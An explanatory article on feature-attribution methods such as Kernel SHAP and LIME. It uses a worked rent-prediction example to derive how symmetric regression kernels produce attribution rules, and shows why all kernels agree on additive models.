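# Why feature-attribution kernels agree on additive models and can disagree on others

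## What does a feature attribution compute, and what does the kernel do?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model by splitting it into a share for each input feature. If a model estimates the rent for a flat, for example, one share goes to the floor area and another to the location. People use the shares to check whether a model relies on sensible features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. An attribution showed that its predictions depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject.

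Several widely used methods, including LIME (the method of that 2016 paper) and SHAP, amount to a weighted regression over subsets of the features. The kernel is the function that gives each subset its weight. It is unrelated to the kernels of support vector machines and Gaussian processes. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021), a paper on attributions for that kind of model, distinguishes the two in a footnote to avoid confusion. The choice of kernel normally doesn't affect the shares if a model is a sum of functions of single features, but it can change them considerably for other models.

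### From one prediction to a game

Suppose a model predicts a flat's monthly rent by starting at 210 dollars and adding 10 per square metre, another 5 per square metre if the flat is in the city centre, and 80 if it has a balcony. The flats in the data average 60 square metres, half are central, half have a balcony, and the three features are independent. The average prediction, which serves as the baseline, is then 1,000 dollars. For a central flat of 80 square metres with a balcony, the model predicts 1,490 dollars, so an attribution has to divide the 490 dollars above the baseline among the three features.

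The tools for doing so come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group of players might divide what they earn together. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) sets out the translation: the features are the players, and what they earn together is the prediction. A coalition is a subset S of the features whose values one pretends to know, while pretending not to know the others. N stands for the set of all n features. The value function v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S keep the values they have in the case at hand:

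v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here x_S holds the known values and X_rest holds random values for the other features. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, write this as an average over the rows of a dataset. For each row, one keeps the flat's own values for the features in S, copies the remaining values from that row and runs the model on the mixture, then averages the results over all rows. The copied values are realistic together because they come from the same row, but they may not fit the known values. Researchers call this the interventional value function. The conditional value function averages only over cases that match the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that the two functions differ when features depend on each other.

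The game is the whole table of v(S), one entry per coalition, for one prediction. With three features it has eight entries.

| Known features S | v(S) | v(S) − v(∅) |
|---|---|---|
| none (∅) | 1,000 | 0 |
| area | 1,250 | 250 |
| location | 1,150 | 150 |
| balcony | 1,040 | 40 |
| area, location | 1,450 | 450 |
| area, balcony | 1,290 | 290 |
| location, balcony | 1,190 | 190 |
| all three (N) | 1,490 | 490 |

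For example, the entry for area alone is 210, plus 800 for the 80 square metres, plus 200 because the central premium of 400 would apply to half of all flats, plus 40 because half would have a balcony. Textbook games usually start from v(∅) = 0. Here v(∅) is the baseline and is rarely zero, as Hiraki and colleagues stress, so one has to subtract it throughout.

The marginal contribution of feature j to a coalition S that lacks it is the change v(S with j) − v(S). Location contributes 150 dollars when nothing else is known and 200 once the area is known, because the premium for a central location grows with the flat's size and this flat is large. The balcony contributes 40 dollars whatever else is known.

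Attributions should also satisfy efficiency, which means they sum to v(N) − v(∅), here 490 dollars. This requirement rules out two obvious ways of scoring a feature. The first adds each feature alone to the empty coalition and records the gain, which gives 250, 150 and 40, or 440 in total. The second removes each feature from the full set and records the drop, which gives 300, 200 and 40, or 540 in total. The first rule leaves out the 50 dollars that appear only when area and location are both known, and the second counts them twice. Both rules are in use, according to *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which catalogues 26 explanation methods.

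### An average over orders of arrival

Lloyd Shapley's solution, from the early 1950s, adds the players one at a time. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a probability model. The players line up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and each player receives the expected amount by which he raises the worth of those ahead of him. In one example, the players are a landlord with a cornfield and some peasants without land. A landlord in position k adds the crop that k − 1 peasants can grow, and his value is the average of that crop over all positions.

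The flat's three features can arrive in six orders. Area adds 250 dollars in the three orders where it comes before location and 300 in the three where it comes after, an average of 275. Location adds 200 when it comes after area and 150 when it comes before, an average of 175. The balcony always adds 40. These averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 490 because the contributions within each order sum to v(N) − v(∅).

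Nobody needs to list the orders one by one, since all that matters about an order is which features come before j. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula:

φ_j = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with j) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without j

where s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S precede j: there are s! ways to arrange them, (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange the features that follow, and n! orders altogether. Covert and colleagues list the conditions that single this rule out. Besides efficiency they include equal shares for features that contribute equally to every coalition, and a share of zero for a feature that never contributes anything.

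The formula requires a lot of computation. It uses v(S) for all 2^n coalitions, more than a billion for a model with 30 features, and each v(S) is itself an average over many runs of the model.

### The same numbers from a regression

The kernel enters through a different route to the same shares. Instead of averaging contributions, one looks for shares whose simple sums imitate the game as closely as possible. Choose φ_1, ..., φ_n to minimise

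Σ π(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of φ_j for j in S)]², summed over the coalitions S,

subject to efficiency, φ_1 + ... + φ_n = v(N) − v(∅).

The expression in square brackets is the error on one coalition S, the difference between the sum of its members' shares and the amount by which v(S) exceeds the baseline. The kernel π(S) determines how much that error counts. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the procedure as fitting an additive game, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount to any coalition it joins, to a game that may not be additive.

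Which weights should one use? Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, gave a kernel for which the solution is exactly the Shapley value:

π(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n,s) · s · (n − s))

with C(n,s) the number of coalitions of size s. A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, stated the result as a theorem and built a method on it, Kernel SHAP. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition. Lundberg and Lee take this as an infinite weight, which forces the fit to be perfect at both ends, and that comes to the same thing as subtracting v(∅) and imposing efficiency. A footnote to the 2017 paper concedes that econometrics already had an equivalent minimisation.

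In their proof, they put a finite weight c on the two extreme coalitions, let c grow without bound, and assumed that the solutions converge to the solution of the limiting problem. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, points out that this does not hold in general and needs its own proof. He avoids this step by using the two exact conditions to eliminate two unknowns before minimising, then solves the remaining least-squares problem in full and shows that the theorem still holds.

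Lundberg and Lee offered an intuition in 2016 for why a regression can reproduce an average over orders of arrival. The mean of a set of numbers is the single value with the smallest total squared distance to them, so fitting a single value by least squares produces the mean. A Shapley value is the difference between two weighted means, one over coalitions that contain the feature and one over coalitions that lack it. The regression therefore needs weights that make the two calculations match.

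For the flat, n = 3, so the Shapley kernel gives every coalition of one or two features the same weight, 1/3. Shares of 275, 175 and 40 dollars leave an error of 25 dollars on four of these six coalitions and no error on the other two, so the squared errors sum to 2,500. No other division of the 490 dollars gives a smaller sum.

If the model and the game stay the same but each pair of features counts four times as much as each single feature, the best division becomes 280, 180 and 30. Its unweighted squared errors total 2,800, which is worse than the total for the Shapley values. Under the new weights, though, its total is 5,500, against 6,250 for the Shapley values. The balcony's share falls by a quarter, to 30 dollars, although it adds exactly 40 dollars to every coalition.

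The regression has a practical advantage for models with many features because one can fit it to a sample of coalitions. Kernel SHAP, as Covert and Lee describe it, draws each coalition with a probability proportional to its Shapley weight and then fits an ordinary constrained regression to the draws, so the kernel also determines how likely each coalition is to be evaluated. In 250 repeated runs on one prediction from a census income dataset, Covert and Lee found that nearly all the error came from random variation between samples rather than bias. With enough draws, then, the estimates approach the kernel's exact answer, and more sampling will not make two kernels agree if their exact answers differ.

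### LIME's kernel and the Shapley kernel

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is slightly older than Kernel SHAP and rests on another idea. A complicated model may look roughly linear if one stays close enough to a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. They switch off random selections of parts, run the model on each mutilated version, and fit a linear function to the results. Versions close to the original get the most weight, through the kernel

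π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)² / σ²)

where D measures the distance between the original x and the altered version z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. In the language of coalitions, the weight is greatest when nearly all features are present and shrinks as more go missing.

The Shapley kernel depends only on the size of the coalition and, unlike the exponential kernel, gives size s the same weight as size n − s. The next table compares the two kernels for ten features. The exponential column assumes a width σ at which each missing feature halves the weight, and both columns are scaled so that a coalition of nine features has weight 1.

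| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Shapley kernel | Exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.014 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley kernel is U-shaped when plotted against coalition size. With ten features, a coalition with one known feature has the same weight as a coalition with nine, and seventy times the weight of a coalition with five. Because there are many more coalitions of size five, all 252 of them together have about 36% of the combined weight of the ten single-feature coalitions. With only three features, the U shape doesn't appear because coalitions of sizes one and two have equal weight.

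The left arm of the U is hard to justify by LIME's reasoning, because a flat about which we know only the balcony is not close to the flat in question. *Alternative Methods to SHAP Derived from Properties of Kernels* (Hiraki, Ishihara and Shino, 2024) makes this point and proposes kernels whose weights rise with coalition size. The paper calls the curve concave, though a curve with its peaks at the ends is convex. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue instead that LIME's weights lack a justification, because they were chosen heuristically and the resulting shares can violate efficiency.

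Some early evidence suggested that the choice of kernel matters. In the 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee used both methods to explain a decision tree with ten features and found that some estimated effects changed sign. For a tree that used only 3 of its 100 features, the sizes of the effects shifted noticeably. They blamed the kernel, but they ran LIME from its public software, and LIME differs from Kernel SHAP in other ways too. Its regression does not impose efficiency, and it includes a penalty that keeps the number of features in the explanation small. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) helps separate the parts by describing Kernel SHAP as a combination of a linear function, squared error, on-off perturbations and one particular kernel. A clean test has to change only the kernel and keep the other ingredients and the efficiency constraint fixed.

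### Two meanings of "additive"

Lundberg and Lee call a method "additive feature attribution" if its explanation has the form φ_0 plus a sum of φ_j over the features present. Only the explanation has to be additive. The model can be a deep neural network whose inputs interact in any way, and under the efficiency constraint the shares φ_j still add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

Additive models are a much narrower class. They have the form f(x) = f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn), where each feature acts through its own function, which can have any shape. The rent model is not additive, because the central premium depends on the floor area, but its shares still sum to 490 dollars under either of the weightings above. If the premium were a flat 300 dollars instead of 5 dollars per square metre, the model would be additive. Location would then contribute 150 dollars to every coalition it joins,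 just as the balcony always contributes 40.

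## Which kernels have been proposed, and what rule does each produce?

Almost any assignment of weights to coalitions can serve as a kernel, but nearly all the kernels proposed in the literature are symmetric, meaning that the weight π(s) depends only on the coalition's size s. In their 2024 paper on alternatives to SHAP, Hiraki and colleagues solved the efficient regression in closed form for symmetric kernels. Their formula gives each kernel's attribution rule without fitting a regression.

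### Solving the regression for any symmetric kernel

The regression minimises the weighted squared errors subject to efficiency. Setting the derivative with respect to φ_j to zero gives one condition for each feature:

2 Σ π(s) · [(sum of φ_k for k in S) − (v(S) − v(∅))] = λ, summed over the coalitions S ≠ N that contain j

Here λ is the multiplier for the efficiency constraint. The full coalition N drops out because efficiency makes its error zero.

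Now take the conditions for two features i and j and subtract one from the other. The multiplier disappears, and so does every coalition that contains both features, since it occurs in both sums. The coalitions that remain come in pairs. For each S that contains neither feature, there is one coalition "S with i" and one coalition "S with j". These two have the same size and therefore the same weight, so the shares of the other members of S cancel as well. This leaves

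(φ_i − φ_j) · Σ π(s+1) = Σ π(s+1) · [v(S with i) − v(S with j)]

where both sums run over the coalitions S without i and j. Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not move the minimum, so one may scale it to make the sum on the left equal 1. Counting coalitions by size turns this condition into

C(n−2, 0) · π(1) + C(n−2, 1) · π(2) + ... + C(n−2, n−2) · π(n−1) = 1

Let A_j be the sum of π(s) · v(S) over all coalitions S ≠ N that contain j. The right-hand side above is then A_i − A_j, because coalitions with both features again cancel. So φ_j − A_j is the same number for every feature, and efficiency determines what that number is:

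φ_j = A_j + [v(N) − v(∅) − (A_1 + ... + A_n)] / n

Each feature's share starts as the weighted sum of the values of the coalitions that contain it. Every share then receives the same correction so that the shares add up to the required total.

The scaling is easy to overlook. Hiraki and colleagues list it as an explicit condition in the June 2024 version of their paper but mention it only in passing in the later version. Scaling the weights does not affect the regression but greatly changes the formula's result. For the flat, Lundberg and Lee's weights of 1/3 make the sum 2/3 instead of 1, and using them unscaled in the formula gives about 238, 171 and 81 dollars for area, location and balcony. These still add up to 490, so an efficiency check would not catch the mistake. With the correct weights of 1/2, and all values measured from the baseline, the totals A_j are 495, 395 and 260 dollars.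 The correction is (490 − 1,150)/3 = −220, so the shares are 275, 175 and 40 dollars, which are the Shapley values.

The same thing happens for any number of features. In general the scaled Shapley kernel has n in the numerator where Lundberg and Lee had n − 1:

π(s) = n / (C(n,s) · s · (n − s))

We can identify this rule from the coefficient of v(S) in the closed form. If S contains j, the coefficient is π(s)(n − s)/n, because A_j includes the term for S once and the correction subtracts s/n of it. If S does not contain j, the coefficient is −π(s) · s/n. With the Shapley kernel, these become (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! and −s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which, apart from the minus sign, are the probabilities in Shapley's average over orders of arrival.

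### Weight on the smallest and largest coalitions only

The cheapest kernels ignore nearly all coalitions. Suppose single features have weight 1 and all other sizes weight 0. The regression then looks only at how much each feature achieves alone, and A_j is simply v(j). The result is the equal surplus value, ES:

ES_j = v(j) − v(∅) + [v(N) − v(∅) − (sum of all v(i) − v(∅))] / n

ES gives each feature its solo gain and splits the remaining surplus equally among all features. For the flat, the surplus is 50 dollars, so ES returns about 266.67, 166.67 and 56.67. The balcony's share includes a third of the surplus, although the surplus arises from the interaction between area and location.

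Another kernel gives weight only to coalitions that lack a single feature. Then A_j is the sum of v(N without k) over all k other than j, which is a constant minus v(N without j). *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution* (Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting rule as a "reverse" equal surplus. Game theorists, who formalised it in the 1980s, call it the egalitarian nonseparable contribution (ENSC). Feature j first gets v(N) − v(N without j), the drop in the prediction when it alone becomes unknown. The difference between the total and the sum of these drops is then split equally among the features. In the flat example, the drops add up to 50 dollars more than the total, so each feature's share is reduced by 16.67 dollars and the balcony ends up with 23.33.

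ES and ENSC each require only n + 2 values of the game instead of 2^n, so 32 for a model with 30 features.

Condevaux, Harispe and Mussard (2022) brought equal surplus to feature attribution in *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-based Attribution Methods* and introduced a new rule, FESP (Fair-Efficient-Symmetric-Perturbation). They reported better attribution maps than the state of the art for image and text classifiers. The kernel version of FESP gives weight w to single features, 1 − w to coalitions of size n − 1, and 0 to coalitions of sizes in between.

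The formula that Hiraki and colleagues print for FESP in 2024 cannot be right, however. It reads

φ_j = w · [v(j) − v(∅)] + (1 − w) · [v(∅) − v(N without j)]

For the flat with w = 1/2, the shares would sum to −245 dollars instead of 490. The closed form shows where the slip lies. It gives v(N without j) the factor −(1 − w), as printed, but the constant next to it has to be v(N):

φ_j = w · [v(j) − v(∅)] + (1 − w) · [v(N) − v(N without j)]

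Even this version is efficient only for a particular w. If G is the sum of the solo gains and D the sum of the drops, efficiency requires

w = [D − (v(N) − v(∅))] / (D − G)

For the flat, w = (540 − 490)/(540 − 440) = 1/2, and the shares are 275, 175 and 40. With any other w, the kernel regression adds an equal correction for each feature, and the outcome is w times ES plus 1 − w times ENSC. (A later section returns to the half-and-half mixture, ESENSC.)

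Since w depends on the game, this form of FESP uses a different kernel for each prediction. It also has a problem when G and D lie on the same side of the total, because w is then outside the range from 0 to 1 and one of the weights is negative. Hiraki and colleagues (2026) construct a rule with the same balancing weight by adapting the Gately value from game theory. When the weight is outside that range, their rule instead divides the total in proportion to the solo gains or to the drops.

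### Kernels that use every coalition size

The simplest kernel is uniform, giving every coalition the same weight. Scaled correctly, that weight is 1/2^(n−2) for n features. This kernel produces the least-squares prenucleolus, which Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo introduced into game theory in 1996. With three features, the Shapley kernel is also uniform, so the two rules give the same attributions. With four or more features, the two kernels have different weights.

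Hiraki and colleagues propose three kernels that follow LIME's idea of locality. The linear kernel is proportional to s. The exponential kernel is proportional to 2^s, so each additional known feature doubles the weight. This kernel is a special case of LIME's. If the distance between the case and an altered version is the square root of the number of missing features, LIME's kernel becomes exp(−(n − s)/σ²), and a width σ of about 1.2 produces the doubling. The third kernel, which appears only in the later version of the paper, is proportional to s(2n − s), which equals n² − (n − s)². Its weight therefore falls with the square of the number of missing features, slowly at first and then faster.

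With ten features, a second missing feature reduces a coalition's weight by 50% under the exponential kernel, 11% under the linear kernel and 3% under the concave kernel. Hiraki and colleagues compare the concave kernel to the Epanechnikov kernel, a standard choice for smoothing data in statistics.

| Kernel | Scaled weight π(s) for sizes 1 to n − 1 | Rule | Origin | Balcony's share ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
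| Shapley | n / (C(n,s) · s · (n − s)) | Shapley value | Game theory; Lundberg and Lee for features | 40.00 |
| Single features | 1 for s = 1, otherwise 0 | ES | Game theory; Condevaux and colleagues for features | 56.67 |
| One feature missing | 1 for s = n − 1, otherwise 0 | ENSC | Game theory, 1980s | 23.33 |
| Both ends | w for s = 1, 1 − w for s = n − 1, otherwise 0 | FESP | Condevaux and colleagues | 40.00 |
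| Uniform | 1 / 2^(n−2) | Least-squares prenucleolus | Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1996 | 40.00 |
| Linear | s / (n · 2^(n−3)) | No older name | Hiraki and colleagues, 2024 | 34.44 |
| Exponential | 2^(s−1) / 3^(n−2) | LIME-type rule with efficiency | Hiraki and colleagues, 2024 | 34.44 |
| Concave | s(2n − s) / ((3n² − n + 2) · 2^(n−4)) | No older name | Hiraki and colleagues, 2024 | 36.15 |

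The linear and exponential kernels agree on the flat only because it has three features, so both give a pair of features twice the weight of a single feature.

The weight of one coalition is a poor guide to how local a kernel is overall, because there are so many mid-sized coalitions. With ten features, the ten coalitions that lack exactly one feature make up nearly 20% of the Shapley kernel's total weight over sizes 1 to 9, compared with about 9% of the exponential kernel's and under 2% of the linear kernel's. Despite its U shape, the Shapley kernel therefore puts a larger share of its weight immediately around the case than an exponential kernel of this width does.

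### Rules without the efficiency constraint

LIME's regression does not impose efficiency. It fits an intercept along with the shares, and it can include the empty and full coalitions as ordinary data points with finite weights. Covert and colleagues point out that LIME in this sense generalises several other attribution techniques, which can be obtained by choosing the kernel.

A kernel that gives equal weight to the full coalition and the n coalitions that lack one feature, and no weight to the rest, produces the leave-one-out rule, in which the share of feature j is v(N) − v(N without j). The regression has n + 1 data points and n + 1 unknowns, so it fits perfectly and these shares are the only solution. Occlusion, which blanks out one part of an image at a time, uses this rule. So do permutation tests, which scramble one feature at a time and measure the drop in a model's accuracy over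 a dataset. By the same argument, a kernel that weights only the empty coalition and the single-feature coalitions produces the add-one-alone rule, v(j) − v(∅). ENSC and ES are these two rules, respectively, with the same amount added to every feature's share to satisfy efficiency.

If all 2^n coalitions have equal weight, the regression returns the Banzhaf value, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who used the idea to measure voting power:

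β_j = (1/2^(n−1)) · Σ [v(S with j) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without j

The Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition it could join, while the Shapley value puts equal weight on every order in which the features could arrive. The two values are the same for the flat. They differ when, for example, there are three features and the prediction rises by 1 only once all three are known. Each feature then changes the prediction in one of the four coalitions it could join, so the Banzhaf values are 1/4 each and leave a quarter of the total unassigned. The Shapley values are 1/3 each.

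LIME's own kernel leads to a close relative. Up to a constant, exp(−(n − s)/σ²) is a product with a factor exp(1/σ²) for each feature that is present and a factor 1 for each that is absent. Divide the weights by their total, and they become the probabilities of a simple random experiment in which each feature joins the coalition independently of the others, with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

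Because the features join independently, the on-off variables in the regression are uncorrelated under these weights. With a free intercept, each coefficient is then the same as in a regression on that feature alone. For an on-off variable, that is the average of v(S) when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent. The other features have the same distribution in both cases, so the difference is an average of marginal contributions:

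β_j = Σ p^s (1 − p)^(n−1−s) · [v(S with j) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without j

This is a weighted Banzhaf value with inclusion probability p. A very wide kernel has p close to 1/2 and gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, while a very narrow one has p close to 1 and approaches leave-one-out. Since p is at least 1/2 at every width, LIME's kernel cannot approach the add-one-alone rule.

The result assumes a regression over all coalitions, without LIME's sampling or its penalty on long explanations. It also assumes that the squared distance is proportional to the number of missing features. Otherwise, the weights don't split into one factor per feature.

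The results depend on how the intercept is treated. The following table shows three regressions on the flat, all with the kernel 2^s, for which p = 2/3.

| Regression with weights 2^s | Area | Location | Balcony | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free intercept, no efficiency | 283.33 | 183.33 | 40.00 | 506.67 |
| Intercept fixed at v(∅), no efficiency | 273.81 | 173.81 | 30.48 | 478.10 |
| Intercept fixed at v(∅), efficiency imposed | 277.78 | 177.78 | 34.44 | 490.00 |

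Only the regression with a free intercept gives the balcony 40 dollars, the amount it adds to every coalition. To do this, it fits a baseline of about 978 dollars instead of using 1,000. Hiraki and colleagues solve the problem in the second line as their version of LIME without efficiency, so it is not quite LIME's regression. Their formula for the sum of the shares also contains an error, because it multiplies one feature's weighted total by n where the derivation requires the sum of all n features' totals. For the flat, the formula would therefore give a different result depending on which feature one starts from.

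Comparing the first and last lines, the efficient rule gives every feature exactly 5.56 dollars less than the weighted Banzhaf value, a third of the 16.67 dollars by which the latter overshoots. This is no accident of the example. For two features i and j, the difference between their weighted Banzhaf values works out as

β_i − β_j = Σ p^s (1 − p)^(n−2−s) · [v(S with i) − v(S with j)], summed over S without i and j

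The weights in this sum are the scaled exponential kernel, so the right-hand side is also the difference φ_i − φ_j in the efficient regression. The two rules can therefore differ only by a constant that is the same for all features. With an exponential kernel, the efficient regression adds the same amount to each weighted Banzhaf value so that they sum to the total that efficiency requires. The least-squares prenucleolus is the case p = 1/2, where the weighted Banzhaf values are the ordinary Banzhaf values.

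Correcting every feature's attribution by the same amount does not change the order of the features, so LIME's kernel gives the same ranking with or without the constraint, provided the unconstrained regression has a free intercept or one fixed at v(∅).

### Least-squares values in game theory

Most of this predates its use in machine learning. In 1988, Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau obtained the Shapley value from a weighted least-squares problem. This is the econometric minimisation that Lundberg and Lee acknowledge in their footnote.

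Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo based their rules on the excess of a coalition, which is what the coalition could earn by itself minus what its members receive. A large excess gives the members reason to complain. An older rule, the nucleolus, makes the largest excess as small as possible. The least-squares prenucleolus of 1996 instead minimises the variance of the excesses over all coalitions, so that complaints are as even as possible. In a second paper in 1998, they let each coalition's weight in this minimisation depend on its size and called the resulting rules the family of least square values.

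With a symmetric kernel, minimising the variance of the excesses gives the same solution as minimising squared errors. Every feature belongs to equally many coalitions of each size, so the weighted average of the excesses depends only on the sum of the features' shares. Efficiency fixes that sum, so subtracting the average from each excess changes the minimum value but not the shares that achieve it. Hiraki and colleagues note in a footnote that the 1998 problem simplifies to theirs. Their closed form is in effect the solution to a problem that game theorists had already solved, and their new contribution is the kernels they put into it.

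The family also has a place within a larger one. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, use a theorem by Radzik and Driessen from 2013 that describes all rules that are efficient, linear in the game and symmetric between features. With the game measured from its baseline, every such rule has the form

φ_j = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [b_(s+1) · v(S with j) − b_s · v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without j

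with b_0 = 0, b_n = 1 and freely chosen constants b_1 to b_(n−1). This is Shapley's formula with an adjustable factor for each coalition size. Matching it against the closed form shows that b_s is the kernel's weight at size s divided by the Shapley kernel's weight at that size, both scaled. The Shapley value has b_s = 1 throughout, and equal surplus has b_1 = n − 1 and zeros elsewhere. The consensus value, which is the average of those two rules, corresponds to the average of their kernels.

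In these terms, the scaling condition requires b_1 to b_(n−1) to average 1. The solidarity value, a rule in the larger family that Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also list, does not meet this condition, because it has b_s = 1/(s + 1) and so all its constants are at most 1/2. No symmetric kernel can therefore produce it in the efficient regression, and it does not give each feature its fixed contribution in an additive game.

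## Why does the kernel drop out when the model is additive?

With a fixed central premium of 300 dollars, the rent model is additive. It predicts 1,390 dollars for the flat in the earlier examples, 390 above the baseline, and every kernel gives the same attributions: 200 dollars for area, 150 for location and 40 for the balcony. An additive model always produces an additive game, which a regression can fit exactly. Since there are no errors to weight, the choice of kernel doesn't affect the result.

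### From an additive model to an additive game

In the appendix to their 2024 paper, Hiraki and colleagues call a game additive if the gains of any two coalitions S and T without a common feature simply add up:

v(S and T together) − v(∅) = [v(S) − v(∅)] + [v(T) − v(∅)]

Adding the features of a coalition S one at a time shows that this is the same as each feature j having a fixed amount a_j, with v(S) − v(∅) equal to the sum of a_j over the features in S.

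Their Lemma A.1 derives these amounts from the model. If f(x) = f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn), the average prediction with the features in S known is

v(S) = (sum of f_j(x_j) for j in S) + (sum of E[f_j(X_j)] for j not in S)

The baseline v(∅) is the sum of all n averages. Subtracting it removes the terms of the unknown features and leaves

a_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

a_j is feature j's term in this case minus that term's average. The function f_j can have any shape. If it is linear, a_j is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean.

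The features do not have to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the terms are related. The interventional value function therefore averages each term separately. Suppose half the flats in the data are central and measure 40 square metres, while the other half are outside the centre and measure 80. When only the balcony is known, the other features are taken from flats in the data. The model predicts 210 + 400 + 300 + 80 = 990 dollars with the features of a small central flat and 210 + 800 + 80 = 1,090 with those of a large flat outside the centre. The average is 1,040, which is 40 dollars above the baseline, as with independent features. The conditional value function averages over different rows for different coalitions, so this step can fail for that function, as a later section shows.

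In practice, a program replaces the expectations with averages over a sample of rows. If it uses the same rows for every coalition, the game it computes is still exactly additive, with sample averages in the formula for a_j. If it draws new rows for each coalition, the average of f_j varies between coalitions, so the game is additive only up to sampling noise.

### An example with three features

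Take a baseline of 10 and a = (1, 2, 3).

| Known features S | v(S) | v(S) − v(∅) |
|---|---|---|
| none (∅) | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 13 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 14 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 15 | 5 |
| all three (N) | 16 | 6 |

For three features, the weights in Shapley's average are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, as Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write out. Feature 2 therefore gets

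(12 − 10)/3 + (13 − 11)/6 + (15 − 13)/6 + (16 − 14)/3 = 2

The same calculation gives 1 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 3. Equal surplus (ES) starts from the solo gains of 1, 2 and 3. These already sum to the total gain of 6, so there is no surplus to share. Leave-one-out measures the drop from the full coalition when each feature is removed. The drops are 16 − 15, 16 − 14 and 16 − 13, which are again 1, 2 and 3.

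The closed form from the previous section gives the same shares for both kernels, although the intermediate numbers differ. With the Shapley kernel, whose scaled weights are 1/2 here, the weighted totals A_j are 4, 5 and 6, and the correction is −3. The linear kernel gives single features a weight of 1/3 and pairs a weight of 2/3, so the totals are 5, 6 and 7, and the correction is −4.

An additive game can reveal errors in a kernel's scaling, but not in its shape. With Lundberg and Lee's unscaled weights, the closed form gives about 1.33, 2 and 2.67, which are plainly wrong. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, give C(n−2, s−1) as the weights that produce the Shapley value, but the correct weights are proportional to the reciprocal. Kultti and Salonen (2005), in *Minimum Norm Solutions for Cooperative Games*, give the correct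 weights as (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!/(n − 1)!, which is another way of writing the scaled Shapley kernel. With four features, the inverted formula gives pairs twice the weight of single features instead of half. Testing on an additive game can't reveal this error, because the inverted weights also return the correct shares.

### A perfect fit under any weights

If φ_j = a_j in the regression, the error on a coalition S is v(S) − v(∅) minus the sum of the a_j in S. In an additive game this error is zero for every S, so the weighted sum of squared errors is zero whatever the weights. It can't be any lower if the weights are non-negative. The a_j also satisfy the efficiency constraint, because they sum to v(N) − v(∅).

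This argument requires very little of the kernel. The weights may depend on which features a coalition contains as well as on how many, so the result isn't limited to symmetric kernels. The intercept can be free, since setting it to v(∅) still gives a perfect fit. The result also holds when minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones. But the objective must consist only of errors, because a penalty on the shares themselves, such as the one in LIME, can give another division a lower objective value than a.

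The coalitions with positive weight must also supply enough equations to determine the shares. Otherwise, other divisions fit as well as φ = a, and the regression has no unique answer. Suppose a kernel in the example gives positive weight only to the coalition containing just feature 1. The regression then requires φ_1 = 1, and efficiency gives φ_2 + φ_3 = 5. The correct shares (1, 2, 3) satisfy both equations, but so do (1, 5, 0) and (1, 2.5, 2.5).

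Symmetric kernels rarely have this problem. If a kernel gives positive weight to even one size between 1 and n − 1, every coalition of that size must fit exactly. Swapping a member i of such a coalition for an outsider j shows that φ_i − φ_j = a_i − a_j, and efficiency then gives φ_i = a_i for every i. So when efficiency holds, a non-negative symmetric kernel fails only if it gives zero weight to all these sizes. In the example, such a kernel would allow (2, 2, 2) or any other numbers that sum to 6.

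With a free intercept and no efficiency constraint, a symmetric kernel must give weight to at least two coalition sizes, one of them between 1 and n − 1, to determine the shares uniquely. The single-feature kernel that produces ES uses only one size. In the example, it requires φ_0 + φ_1 = 11, φ_0 + φ_2 = 12 and φ_0 + φ_3 = 13. An intercept of 10 with shares (1, 2, 3) and an intercept of 0 with shares (11, 12, 13) both fit these equations exactly.

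Game theorists have not always stated this condition. Faigle and Grabisch object that *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1998) claims a unique solution for any choice of weights. The objection is correct but matters little for non-negative symmetric weights, where the only exception is the kernel that gives zero weight to all intermediate sizes.

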